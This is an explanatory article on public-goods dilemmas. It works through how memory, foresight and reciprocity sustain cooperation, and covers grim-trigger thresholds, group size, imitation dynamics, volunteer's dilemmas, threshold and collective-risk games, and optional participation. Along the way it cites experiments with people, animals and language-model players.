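# Cooperation in public-goods dilemmas without punishment or reputation: what memory, foresight and reciprocity contribute

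## What is a public-goods dilemma, and which assumptions can a model leave out?

The public-goods game is a standard model in economics and evolutionary biology of a group whose members all share a benefit, whether or not they contributed to it. In a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, four farmers depend on one irrigation project. Contributing to its upkeep costs a farmer $10 and raises the value of each of the four farmers' crops by $8. The total benefit is $32, but the farmer who paid gets only $8 of it. Each farmer therefore does better by free-riding, or sharing the benefit without contributing, but if all four free-ride, they get nothing. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, find the same tension in vaccination, the switch to clean energy and protest movements.

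In the general form, n players each choose whether to pay a cost c into a pool. The pool grows by a multiplication factor r, and all n players take equal shares of it. If k of them contribute, the payoffs are:

- for a free-rider, rck/n
- for a contributor, rck/n − c

Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, call this the linear game because the return from the pool rises in proportion to the number of contributors. The ratio r/n is the marginal return, the amount a contributor gets back from each unit they put in. The game is a dilemma only when r is between 1 and n. If r is below 1, the group loses by contributing. If r is above n, each contributor gets back more than they put in, so self-interest is enough reason to contribute.

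With four players, c = 1 and r = 1.6, the marginal return is 0.4. CORE Econ describes a laboratory experiment with the same marginal return, in which people in 16 cities played ten rounds, typically in groups of four.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

If everyone contributes, each player earns 0.6. A lone free-rider earns 1.2, a lone contributor loses 0.6, and if nobody contributes everyone gets 0. (Experimenters usually hand out some money first. That adds the same constant to every payoff and leaves the comparisons alone.)

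In every row, free-riding earns a player 0.6 more than contributing. This makes free-riding a dominant action, meaning that it beats the alternative whatever the others do, so a player needs no beliefs about the others to choose it. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Four players with two options each have 16 possible combinations. In 15 of them, at least one player is contributing and would gain 0.6 by stopping. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which everyone free-rides, although all four players would prefer that everyone contributed.

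The 0.6 is what a player gains by switching from contributing to free-riding, which saves the contribution of 1 but lowers the player's own share by 0.4. A free-rider earns 1 more than a contributor in the same group, because both receive the same share and only the contributor has paid. The distinction between these two amounts matters once players learn by copying each other.

A contribution can also be seen as a gift that leaves the giver 0.6 worse off and gives each of the other three players 0.4. Hauert and McAvoy point out that in an unstructured population, one round of the linear game is equivalent to a set of two-player games, one with each co-player. In the four-player example, each of these would be a donation game in which a cooperator loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.4. This is partly why results about pairs are useful for understanding groups, but the equivalence covers only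 payoffs. A player in a group can't exclude one particular member from the common pool, as they could refuse a particular partner in a pair.

Linearity is a strong assumption. Hauert and McAvoy quote Archetti and Scheuring's observation that nobody has reported a linear public good outside artificial laboratory settings. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* defines a social dilemma more broadly, as a game in which players want their co-players to cooperate, free-riders earn more than contributors within any mixed group, and universal cooperation beats universal defection. In some of these games, a selfish player has a reason to contribute, for instance when one more contributor lifts the pool over a threshold. A selfish player has no such reason in the linear game, which makes it the harder test for any proposed source of cooperation.

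### Five abilities that a model may include

Nothing in the table depends on the past or the future, and the players can only contribute or not. Models that end in cooperation usually relax these assumptions by giving their agents memory, foresight, reciprocity, punishment or reputation.

Memory is the number of past rounds on which an agent's choice can depend. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) classifies two-player strategies by memory. A player who remembers nothing has only unconditional strategies, which are to cooperate always, never, or with some fixed probability. A player who remembers the partner's last move can use reactive strategies such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies that move. A player who also remembers their own last move can set a separate probability of cooperating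 for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Omitting memory from a mathematical model therefore gives players fewer strategies, while omitting it in a study of language models means leaving the record of past rounds out of the prompt. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), language models play a three-player public-goods game with r = 1.5 and are shown between 0 and 80 of the preceding rounds.

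An agent with foresight gives weight to later payoffs and forecasts how others will respond to what it does now. *Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) combines these two parts in one rule. Neither part has any effect without the other. Suppose a player values the next round as much as this one but treats the others' future contributions as fixed. Contributing then lowers the player's payoff by 0.6 in every round and brings no later gain, so the player free-rides however patient they are. A player who forecasts perfectly but cares only about the present round has no use for the forecast. Agents without foresight are myopic and choose whatever gives them the highest payoff against the others' current behaviour.

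Whether the game continues is a separate assumption. Modellers commonly represent it by a continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows, so the game is one-shot when δ = 0. In the formulas, δ plays the same role as the weight an agent puts on the next round.

Reciprocity means making one's own contribution depend on what others contributed before, for example by contributing only if all three groupmates did so in the last round. It needs at least one round of memory, since individuals have to keep track of their past interactions, as Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) write in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. But a model can include memory without reciprocity, for example if its agents see 80 rounds of history and free-ride regardless. Foresight gives little reason to contribute unless somebody reacts to contributions. Even then, the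 gain from that reaction has to outweigh the immediate loss of 0.6, which depends on how heavily the player weights later rounds.

The word "reciprocity" can refer to a strategy or a preference. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, distinguishes weak reciprocity, where responding in kind is profitable for the agent, from strong reciprocity, where the agent does so even at a loss. CORE Econ defines reciprocity as a preference for helping people who are themselves helpful. In a round that everyone knows is the last, a purely strategic reciprocator has no reason to contribute, but someone with the preference may well continue to.

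Punishment adds a second decision to the round, in which a player can lower another player's payoff, usually by giving up some of their own. In the model of *When Punishment Pays*, players first choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish defectors, and the two choices can evolve independently. Punishing requires knowing who has just contributed, but no memory of earlier rounds. In a model without punishment, the round ends once players receive their shares of the pool.

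Reputation is information about a player's past conduct that reaches people who did not deal with that player. It makes indirect reciprocity possible. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, distinguish direct reciprocators, who use only their own experience, from indirect reciprocators, who also use other people's. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, model indirect reciprocity in groups. Each round brings together n players drawn at random from a very large population. Observers label each player good or bad according to a shared norm, and each player's next partners see these labels before deciding whether to contribute.

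Reputation requires information that travels between partners, which memory alone does not provide. It can partly replace private memory, since an agent who reads a label need not recall anything. Modellers also make assumptions about how well the information travels. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* notes that many models let everyone learn the outcome of every interaction, whereas real social information is often incomplete. To omit reputation, a modeller gives new partners no access to each other's records. Four people who stay together for ten rounds and see each other's contributions are not using reputation in this sense, because each has dealt with all the others.

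A model can easily leave out several of these abilities at once by accident. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* notes that one-shot anonymous encounters remove repetition, reputation and other forms of reciprocity together. If cooperation is lower in such encounters than in a repeated game among acquaintances, we can't tell from the comparison which missing element is responsible.

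### Withholding is not the same as punishing

The word "punishment" causes a good deal of confusion because it is used both for withholding contributions and for taking resources away from free-riders. CORE Econ describes a basic experiment in which players could punish free-riders only by ceasing to contribute, and a second version in which they could pay $1 to impose a $3 fine. Wei and colleagues also call it punishment when a player in good standing withholds a contribution from a group with a bad member. Guala uses the word for withdrawn cooperation too, but stresses that costly punishment by strong reciprocators is different because it takes resources away from the free-rider.

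The four-player example shows how withholding a contribution differs from imposing a fine. Suppose three players contribute, one free-rides, and one of the contributors decides to respond. If she withholds her next contribution, she gains 0.6 in the short run, while the free-rider and the other two contributors each lose 0.4. If she can instead buy fines at the experiment's rate of one to three, she pays 0.2 and the free-rider loses 0.6, which is exactly the gain from free-riding. The other two contributors lose nothing. Withholding in protest also looks the same as free-riding to anyone who sees only the contributions.

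Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, acknowledge that everyday usage may include withholding, but they reserve the term for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least temporarily. They do so because withholding is fairly easy to explain in evolutionary terms, whereas harming someone at a loss to oneself is not. They start from a definition by Clutton-Brock and Parker, which also requires that the target cooperate more afterwards. This requirement seems too strong, because it rules out failed punishment by definition.

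It is clearer to call withholding contributions in response to defection *retaliation* and to keep *punishment* for a separate act, such as a fine. The literature does not use either term consistently. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, for example, treats "retaliation" as a special variant of costly punishment. A claim that cooperation survives "without punishment" may therefore mean that players could not fine each other, or that they could not respond to free-riders at all.

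### How behaviour changes

A model also needs a rule for how agents arrive at their behaviour, and authors do not always state this assumption. Under the classical rule, players know the payoffs and calculate a best response. In the myopic version that Ye and colleagues describe, some players revise their actions at each step, and each picks the action with the highest payoff given the others' current choices. This process stops only at a Nash equilibrium, and in the linear dilemma it ends in universal free-riding from any starting point.

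Payoff-based imitation asks for no understanding of the game. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, use a common form. At intervals the model picks one player at random as the learner. Occasionally the learner adopts a random strategy; otherwise it picks a role model and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_model − π_learner)))

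where the two π's are the players' payoffs and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. At β = 0 the learner tosses a fair coin. With β = 1, a contributor who earns 0.2 next to a free-rider who earns 1.2 copies the free-rider about 73% of the time. Biological models often look much the same, with successful strategies leaving more offspring instead of attracting more imitators, and there the individuals need no cognitive abilities at all.

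Individual trial and error is the third rule. The players of Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues try out a random alternative strategy and compare its payoff with that of their present one, using the same formula. Since the comparison is with the player's own alternatives, the relevant gap in the one-round game is the 0.6 from switching. For an imitator who looks only at groupmates it is 1. In this example both point towards free-riding, but they need not agree. Raise r to 5, and contributing earns a player 0.25 more than free-riding does, yet in any mixed group the free-riders still come out ahead by 1. A calculating player contributes, and an imitator who watches only groupmates copies the free-riders. (Averaged over many random groups in a large population, the imitator's gap shrinks to the calculator's, because contributors always have one extra contributor in their group, namely themselves.)

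A model's learning rule can also assume more memory than the model seems to allow. Glynatsi and colleagues point out an inconsistency in work on repeated games, where players typically remember a single round when they act but compare precise average payoffs over all rounds and partners when they learn. In their two-player simulations, with a benefit ten times the cost, cooperation reached 98% when learners used these averages and 51% when they used only their last payoff.

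Finding out which rule people follow takes experiments. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports that simulations on networks typically assume people imitate successful neighbours, and that experiments have found cooperation of around 20 to 30%, less than those simulations produce. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) isolated trial-and-error learning by hiding the game from participants. Participants put between 0 and 20 virtual coins into a "black box" with uncertain returns, and the other group members were computer players that contributed at random. With three players and a marginal return of 0.4, the average input had fallen to 4.7 coins by round 16. It was still 9.4 coins when the marginal return was 0.8, and 9.7 in groups of twelve, where a player's own contribution is harder to detect in the payoff.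 When the game lasted 40 rounds, the averages in these last two conditions fell to 6.2 and 5.4 coins. Contributions late in a short experiment can therefore reflect slow learning rather than a wish to cooperate.

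## What happens when foresight, memory or reciprocation is removed?

We can find out what each ability contributes by building a model in which cooperation works and then removing the abilities. Suppose n players meet repeatedly, see what everyone contributed, and play another round with probability δ. All of them use the grim trigger strategy. They contribute until somebody defects, and then never contribute again. This is the most extreme form of retaliation, and it involves no fines and no information from outsiders. The players need memory to know that somebody has defected, and reciprocity to respond. A player who is tempted to defect also needs foresight, or the response will not deter her.

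Compare what she gains and loses. Defecting gains her c(1 − r/n) in that round, which is her contribution minus her own share of it. In every later round she earns nothing, where she would otherwise have earned (r − 1)c. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) further rounds on average. She has no reason to defect if

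c(1 − r/n) ≤ (r − 1)c × δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

In the four-player game with r = 1.6, a player who defects gains 0.6 immediately and loses 0.6 in each later round. An average of one further round is therefore enough to deter defection, so the threshold is δ = 0.5.

The threat must also be credible, meaning that the others would stop contributing after a defection. They would, because each player then expects the rest to free-ride forever, and the best reply to that is to free-ride too. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for any number of players and for any game in which some outcome is better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium.

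### Group size can push the threshold either way

People often say that larger groups find it harder to cooperate. In this model, that depends on what stays constant as the group grows.

| Players | Threshold for δ with r fixed at 1.6 | Threshold for δ with r/n fixed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.621 | 0.015 |

With r fixed, each contribution produces the same total benefit however many people share it. In a large group, a contributor gets back almost nothing from their own contribution, so the gain from defecting approaches the full contribution c. The loss once cooperation collapses stays at 0.6c per round, so the threshold rises towards 1/r, or 0.625. With the marginal return r/n fixed, the gain from defecting stays at 0.6c, but each new member makes full cooperation more valuable. In a group of ten, r is 4 and each player loses 3c per round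 if cooperation collapses. A fixed r suits a good that people divide among themselves, such as irrigation water, while a fixed r/n suits one that a newcomer can use without leaving less for the others, such as free software.

Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found a similar limit in a different model, where the critical value of the discount parameter fell to zero as the group grew and the level of provision stayed fixed. Haag and Lagunoff (2002), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, chose payoffs so that group size would not affect the temptation to defect, and found that the threshold was the same for any number of players. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), a study of one-shot games, concludes that increasing group size by itself reduces cooperation, and can raise it only if the benefit of cooperating grows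 or the cost falls.

### Taking the abilities away one at a time

A player without foresight gives no weight to later rounds. She sees a gain of 0.6 from defecting and no loss, so she defects, even though the others remember everything and would retaliate. She still defects if she gives later rounds some weight but less than the threshold. Real impatience may have a more gradual effect, judging by an experiment with zebra finches reported in *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*.

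If players have foresight but no memory, they cannot make their contributions depend on what happened earlier, so defecting does not change what the others do in later rounds. A defector gains 0.6 and loses nothing afterwards, which means that even a patient player does better by defecting. The other players' memory is what would deter her, since her own memory does not affect what they do.

Players don't need to remember much to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player contributes only if everyone contributed in the previous round. After one defection, everyone free-rides in the next round, which leads them to free-ride in the round after that, and so on forever. One round of memory therefore has the same effect as a complete record, provided that nobody makes mistakes. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that when players see only the last k rounds, cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium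 if k and δ are large enough.

Finally, if players remember and look ahead but nobody reacts to what anyone else does, patience does not sustain cooperation. When the others always contribute, a player who always defects earns 1.2 per round instead of the 0.6 from contributing.

Reciprocity is also a matter of degree, because some members of a group may respond while others carry on regardless. Suppose the three others all start by contributing, and count how many of them would stop for good after a defection:

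- If one would stop, the defector still shares in two contributions and earns 0.8 per round, which is more than the 0.6 she gave up. She defects however patient she is.
- If two would stop, her later income falls to 0.4, and she contributes if δ is at least 0.75.
- If all three would stop, the threshold is 0.5, as before.

In general, a selfish player can be led to cooperate only if the reciprocators and that player together number more than n/r. A group must be this large for its members to gain from contributing when no one else does. In the four-player game n/r is 2.5, so one reciprocator among the other three has no effect on a selfish player, but a second makes cooperation possible.

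| Ability removed | What a player faces if she defects | Result in the four-player game |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains 0.6 now and loses 0.6 in every later round | Full contribution is an equilibrium if δ ≥ 0.5 |
| Foresight | The later loss is real but carries no weight | Everyone free-rides |
| Memory | Nobody's later choices can depend on the defection | Everyone free-rides |
| Reciprocity | The others know about the defection but do not react | Everyone free-rides |

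Selfish agents in the linear game cooperate only when they have all three of foresight, memory and reciprocation. This result doesn't extend to agents who like reciprocating for its own sake, or to non-linear public goods.

### What the threshold does not settle

Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Universal free-riding remains an equilibrium at every δ, because a player who expects the others never to contribute has no reason to contribute. Many other equilibria involve partial cooperation. In the four-player game, for example, three players could contribute forever while the fourth never does, with the three ready to stop if any one of them lapses. Each of the three earns 0.2 per round and could gain an extra 0.6 in one round by defecting, so each keeps contributing if δ is at least 0.75.

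The folk theorem describes this abundance of equilibria. Roughly, if players are patient enough, any feasible set of average payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold them to. In the linear public-goods game that minimum is zero, the payoff when nobody contributes. Because the theorem allows nearly every outcome, it doesn't predict cooperation or any other particular outcome, though it is sometimes cited as an explanation of cooperation.

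Which equilibrium a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, analyse a player who is choosing between the grim trigger and permanent defection, and who thinks that each of the others will pick the grim trigger with probability p. One of their payoff schemes matches the four-player example apart from its units. In that case the grim trigger is the better choice if

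p³ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

The probability is cubed because cooperation lasts only if all three other players cooperate. At δ = 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.5, a player still needs to believe that each of the others has at least a 63% chance of cooperating.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann tested the effect of group size with real players, keeping the threshold for δ the same in groups of two to nine. Participants could change their action at any moment in games that lasted a minute on average. They cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% of the time in groups of nine. The required confidence can explain this difference, since for the payoff scheme just described, p has to be only about 0.2% in a pair but 45% in a group of nine. The incentive to defect from full cooperation can't explain it, because it was the same in all groups. The common view of large groups is therefore partly right,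 but because of the required confidence, which the threshold for δ leaves out.

Players also differ in patience. In Haag and Lagunoff's model, full cooperation requires every member's patience to pass a threshold, and groups with the same average patience cooperate less when their members' patience varies more. The arrangement in the four-player example, where three contribute and one free-rides, would work with an impatient fourth member if the other three are patient enough to contribute without her. But they may not know who is impatient. Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, work out when two players who are unsure of each other's patience can still sustain full cooperation by grim trigger.

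#### A known last round

The calculation also relies on the players never being sure that a round is the last. If they know the game has exactly ten rounds, everybody free-rides in round ten because there are no later rounds to influence. In round nine, they know that everybody will free-ride in round ten whatever they do now, so they free-ride again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players would also free-ride from the start in a game known to last a thousand rounds, however patient they are.

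People don't behave like this, at least not from the start. Ambrus and Pathak note considerable experimental evidence against the prediction that players in a game of fixed length contribute nothing. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, compared fixed and random endings. They put 180 students into fixed groups of four, gave each student five tokens per round and set r at 2, for which the threshold is one third. Some groups knew that they would play six rounds, and others that they would play eleven. In the remaining groups, a die rolled after each round gave a 5/6 chance of playing another.

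Contributions in all three conditions began at about half the tokens. They fell to 1.1 tokens in the last round of the six-round game and 0.5 in the last round of the eleven-round game. Contributions did not collapse in the groups whose ending depended on the die, and the three groups still playing in round eleven contributed 2.7 tokens on average. Over all rounds, contributions averaged 2.7 tokens with a random ending and 2.1 with a known one. Anderson and colleagues add that *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) found no significant difference over all rounds, so the overall effect is less certain than the drop at the end.

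The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not the contribution levels. Students who knew when the game would end contributed well above the predicted zero until late in the game. Those whose game ended at random stayed near half, although full contribution was an equilibrium.

#### Seeing what the others do

The grim trigger works only if players notice that somebody has defected. They needn't know who, because everybody stops contributing anyway. The threshold of 0.015 for a group of 100 therefore looks much less impressive, since it requires 99 people to detect a single missing contribution and then permanently give up a very profitable arrangement.

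Large groups are also more likely to set off the trigger by accident. If each player fails to contribute by mistake in 1% of rounds, the first slip ends cooperation after about 25 rounds on average in a group of four, and usually within two rounds in a group of 100. Forgiving strategies can reduce this damage, but they also reduce what a player loses by defecting deliberately.

When information is noisy enough, no strategy can sustain cooperation. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that if one player's action barely changes the probability of any signal the others might receive, players must behave in every round approximately as they would in a one-shot equilibrium, which in the linear dilemma means free-riding. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that cooperation is impossible if the information the signals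 can carry per player is much smaller than the rate at which players discount the future. More patience can make up for poorer information, but as a group grows, the information per player must not fall far below the discount rate.

### Selection instead of foresight

The players discussed so far calculate which strategy to choose. In an evolutionary model where players instead imitate strategies that earn higher payoffs, they have no foresight, and the result depends on which strategies are available to copy.

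Take unconditional strategies first. A large population contains a share x of players who always contribute, while the rest never do, and groups of n form at random. Any player, of either type, meets (n − 1)x contributors on average. The average payoffs are therefore:

- for a contributor, rc((n − 1)x + 1)/n − c
- for a free-rider, rc(n − 1)x/n

The free-rider leads by c(1 − r/n), and x has dropped out of the difference. In the four-player game the lead is 0.6 whether contributors are rare or almost universal. Under the imitation rule with β = 1, a contributor who compares these averages with a free-rider's switches with a probability of about 65%, while a free-rider in the reverse position switches with a probability of 35%. Both kinds of comparison come up equally often, so the share of contributors tends to fall at every value of x between 0 and 1. A population made up entirely of contributors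 stays that way only until the first free-rider appears. (In a small population contributors can gain ground for a while by luck, but the trend is against them.)

The average payoff in the population is 0.6x, so everyone gets poorer as the free-riders take over. Imitation doesn't stop this, because it depends only on who is ahead. Repeating the game for ten rounds doesn't help either, because it only increases the free-riders' lead to 6.

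Conditional strategies change the result. Let a share x of the population play the grim trigger and the rest always defect, and let players copy each other on the basis of their total payoffs from the whole repeated game. In the first round the grim-trigger players contribute and fall behind by 0.6, as before. After that, every group with a defector in it earns nothing. A group of four grim-trigger players goes on earning 0.6 each per round, and a grim-trigger player lands in such a group with probability x³. Her average lead over a defector is

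0.6 × (x³ × δ/(1 − δ) − 1)

When nearly everyone plays the grim trigger, x is close to 1 and the lead is positive if δ is above 0.5. This is the same threshold that the calculating players faced. Although the players here don't look ahead, later rounds still matter because they add to the payoffs that determine which strategies others copy. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) reports the corresponding result for repeated two-player games, where a population of tit-for-tat or grim-trigger players can resist defectors once δ is high enough.

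This is the same formula that described a player's beliefs, with the population share x in place of the probability p. In games that last ten rounds on average, reciprocators therefore spread only if they already make up 48% of the population. In groups of ten with r = 1.6, they need 81%, because a single defector undermines cooperation for the whole group. Below these levels, selection eliminates them.

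In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) allowed a much larger set of strategies, in which a player's choice could depend in any way on the number of contributors in the last round. Players copied each other according to payoffs averaged over all rounds, and new strategies appeared at random. Cooperation stayed high as long as the games had enough rounds. The most successful strategy was conditional but, unlike the grim trigger, could recover from mistakes. It too could beat defectors only after reaching a critical share of the population, which was smaller when r was larger.

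Tewolde and colleagues found that selection could either lower or raise the average payoff among six language models playing a three-player game with r = 1.5. Each player earns 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. In the one-shot version, selecting for the models that scored best lowered the average payoff from 1.02 to 1.00. When the same players met repeatedly, with δ = 0.8, selection raised it from 1.17 to 1.50. Selection depended only on scores, but language models can reason about later rounds, so this isn't cooperation without foresight.

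Selection can replace foresight only if players keep a strategy long enough for its consequences to affect their payoffs. A player who defects among grim-trigger players earns 1.2 instead of 0.6 in that round, and will conclude that defection works if they judge it by that round alone. Selection also does not protect reciprocity once defectors have gone, because grim-trigger players and unconditional contributors then behave identically and earn the same. Unconditional contributors can therefore spread by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to return.

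## Can cooperation survive among agents with none of the three?

In the linear game, agents that cannot remember, look ahead or respond to each other end up free-riding, whether they calculate or imitate. This result depends on an extra contribution always returning the same r/n to the contributor, and on groups forming at random from the whole population. If either condition changes, these agents may keep contributing, though often because they are now playing a different game.

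### When one contributor is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, a single contributor provides the whole good. Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, gives the example of animals that notice a predator. One alarm call protects them all, but calling is risky. Let b be the value of the good to each player and c the loss from volunteering, with c less than b. A player who expects nobody else to volunteer gains b − c by doing so, which means free-riding is no longer always the best choice. It is best only if somebody else volunteers, because a second contribution adds nothing.

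The cheapest outcome is for exactly one player to volunteer. This is an equilibrium whoever the volunteer is, but identical players who cannot communicate have no way to settle on one of themselves. Suppose instead that they all behave alike and each abstains with probability q. Volunteering earns b − c for certain. Abstaining earns b unless all the others abstain too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Players will leave the choice to chance only if both options pay the same:

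b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

With c/b = 0.5 and four players, q is 0.79, so each player volunteers about 21% of the time and nobody volunteers in about 40% of groups.

| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does | Average payoff | Average payoff if exactly one volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.5b | 0.75b |
| 4 | 21% | 40% | 0.5b | 0.875b |
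| 10 | 7% | 46% | 0.5b | 0.95b |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% | 0.5b | 0.995b |

Adding players makes the good less likely to appear, because each player relies more on the others. The average payoff stays at b − c, which is what the players would get if they all volunteered every time. Archetti points out that they would do better by taking turns, as Florida scrub jays do when they keep watch. But to coordinate this, the players need some way of knowing whose turn it is.

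Imitators can reach the same mixture without calculation. If 21% of a large population always volunteer and the rest never do, both types earn the same on average. When volunteers are rarer than that, they earn more than abstainers and spread. This works only if players also copy people in other groups, because within any mixed group abstainers earn c more than volunteers.

### Thresholds and S-shaped returns

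Many goods need more than one contributor. If a good needs k contributors, a player's contribution matters only when exactly k − 1 others contribute. *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011) reviews a three-player case where the good needs two contributors. If a share x of the population contributes, a player's contribution is decisive with probability 2x(1 − x), and it is worth making when this probability exceeds c/b.

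When c/b = 0.375, contributing earns a player more than not contributing if x is between 25% and 75%. A population that starts above 25% settles at 75%, while one that starts below 25% ends up with no contributors. At 75%, groups produce the good 84% of the time and players earn 0.56b on average. They would earn 0.75b on average if exactly two players in each group contributed every time.

The starting point matters again if the cost changes. Cooperation collapses when c rises above half of b, because 2x(1 − x) is never more than one half. Lowering c afterwards does not restore cooperation, because nobody gains by being the only contributor.

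A threshold is an extreme case of an S-shaped return, where each further contribution adds more than the previous one up to a point and less after it. For example, a cooperative hunt may need several hunters to succeed at all but gain little from the twentieth. Where the curve steepens, each new contributor makes contributing more attractive to others, so any balance between contributors and free-riders is unstable. Where it flattens, each new contributor makes contributing less attractive, and the balance is stable.

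Archetti and Scheuring find that such stable mixtures are common if contributing doesn't reduce a player's payoff too much, although universal free-riding usually remains stable as well. They conclude that a threshold game is a good approximation to most non-linear public goods. Deng and Chu (2011) disagree with that conclusion in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*. In their model, players can contribute any part of their endowment, and the amounts evolve. In the threshold game, everyone giving the threshold amount is an equilibrium, but a few non-contributors are enough to destroy it. With their S-shaped curve, players settle on giving more than half of their endowment if the return is high enough, and this outcome withstands invasion by non-contributors.

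Archetti and Scheuring disagree with Deng and Chu partly about what players can choose. Archetti and Scheuring's players contribute all or nothing, so some can free-ride permanently while others provide the good. Deng and Chu look for a single amount that everybody gives. In both models, cooperation is possible because selfish players sometimes have a reason to contribute. The players still disagree over who should contribute, and they usually end up with less than they could have had.

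### The risk of losing everything

Researchers introduced the collective-risk game to study collective decisions about climate change. The public good in this game is avoiding a disaster. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with six language models as players, each starting with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their savings with probability p.

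To see what players would do without reacting to each other, treat each player's total contribution as a single choice. Suppose that all six give 20. The pool reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. A player who wants to give less should give nothing, because any shortfall misses the target and wastes whatever she did give. She then has 40 units with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. If players care only about their average payoff, she has no reason to deviate when

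20 ≥ 40(1 − p), which means p ≥ 1/2

Sharing the burden unequally does not lower this limit. By the same calculation no player will give more than 40p, so six players will give at most 240p, which is less than 120 whenever p is below one half.

There is also no dilemma below p = 1/2. The group keeps 240(1 − p) on average if nobody contributes and 120 if it reaches the target, so contributing nothing is best for the group as well as for each player. A group that contributes at p = 0.2 is cooperating, but it keeps less on average than it would if nobody contributed.

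When the risk p is above one half, the group does better by reaching the target, and a selfish player will contribute if she expects the others to do their part. But contributing nothing is still an equilibrium, because one player with 40 units cannot reach 120 alone. At p = 0.9, players keep 20 units each if they split the target equally and an average of 4 each if nobody contributes. The players now face a coordination problem, and they may solve it unfairly, since it is also an equilibrium at this risk for three players to give 36 units each, one to give 12 and two to give nothing.

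As in the volunteer's dilemma, copying groupmates is harmful. Huynh and colleagues prove that, unless loss is certain after a missed target, a player who gives less than a groupmate always has the higher expected payoff, even when the group reaches the target.

### The option to stay out

Free-riders need contributors to exploit, and they can't exploit people who leave the game. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, kept the linear return but added a third type of player, the loner, who stays out of the game for a fixed income σ. If contributing costs 1, σ is more than the zero each player earns in a group of free-riders, but less than the r − 1 each earns in a group of contributors. Players choose their type before they know who else is in their group, and they don't change it in response to what others do.

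Contributors, free-riders and loners replace each other in a cycle. When most players contribute, free-riding gives the highest payoff and spreads. When most players free-ride, the game yields almost nothing and players do better by staying out. Once most players are loners, the few who take part play in small groups, where contributing is worthwhile again.

Small groups matter because only those who take part share the pool. With r = 3, in a group of two, each unit returns 1.5 to its contributor, so the group faces no dilemma.

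Contributors can also earn more than free-riders on average while earning less in every group. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and r = 5. The first has eight contributors, who earn 3 each, and two free-riders, who earn 4 each. The second has two contributors, who earn 0, and eight free-riders, who earn 1 each. Free-riders earn 1 more than contributors in both groups, but contributors average 2.4 and free-riders 1.6, because most contributors are in the first group, where payoffs are higher.

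Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001) showed in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* that the cycle lasts only if r is greater than 2, because even the smallest possible group has two members. In a four-player game with r = 1.6, cooperation appears only in brief bursts, and nearly everyone stays out the rest of the time. With r = 3 and σ = 1, the population cycles around a point where 29% stay out and the others are split equally between contributors and free-riders.

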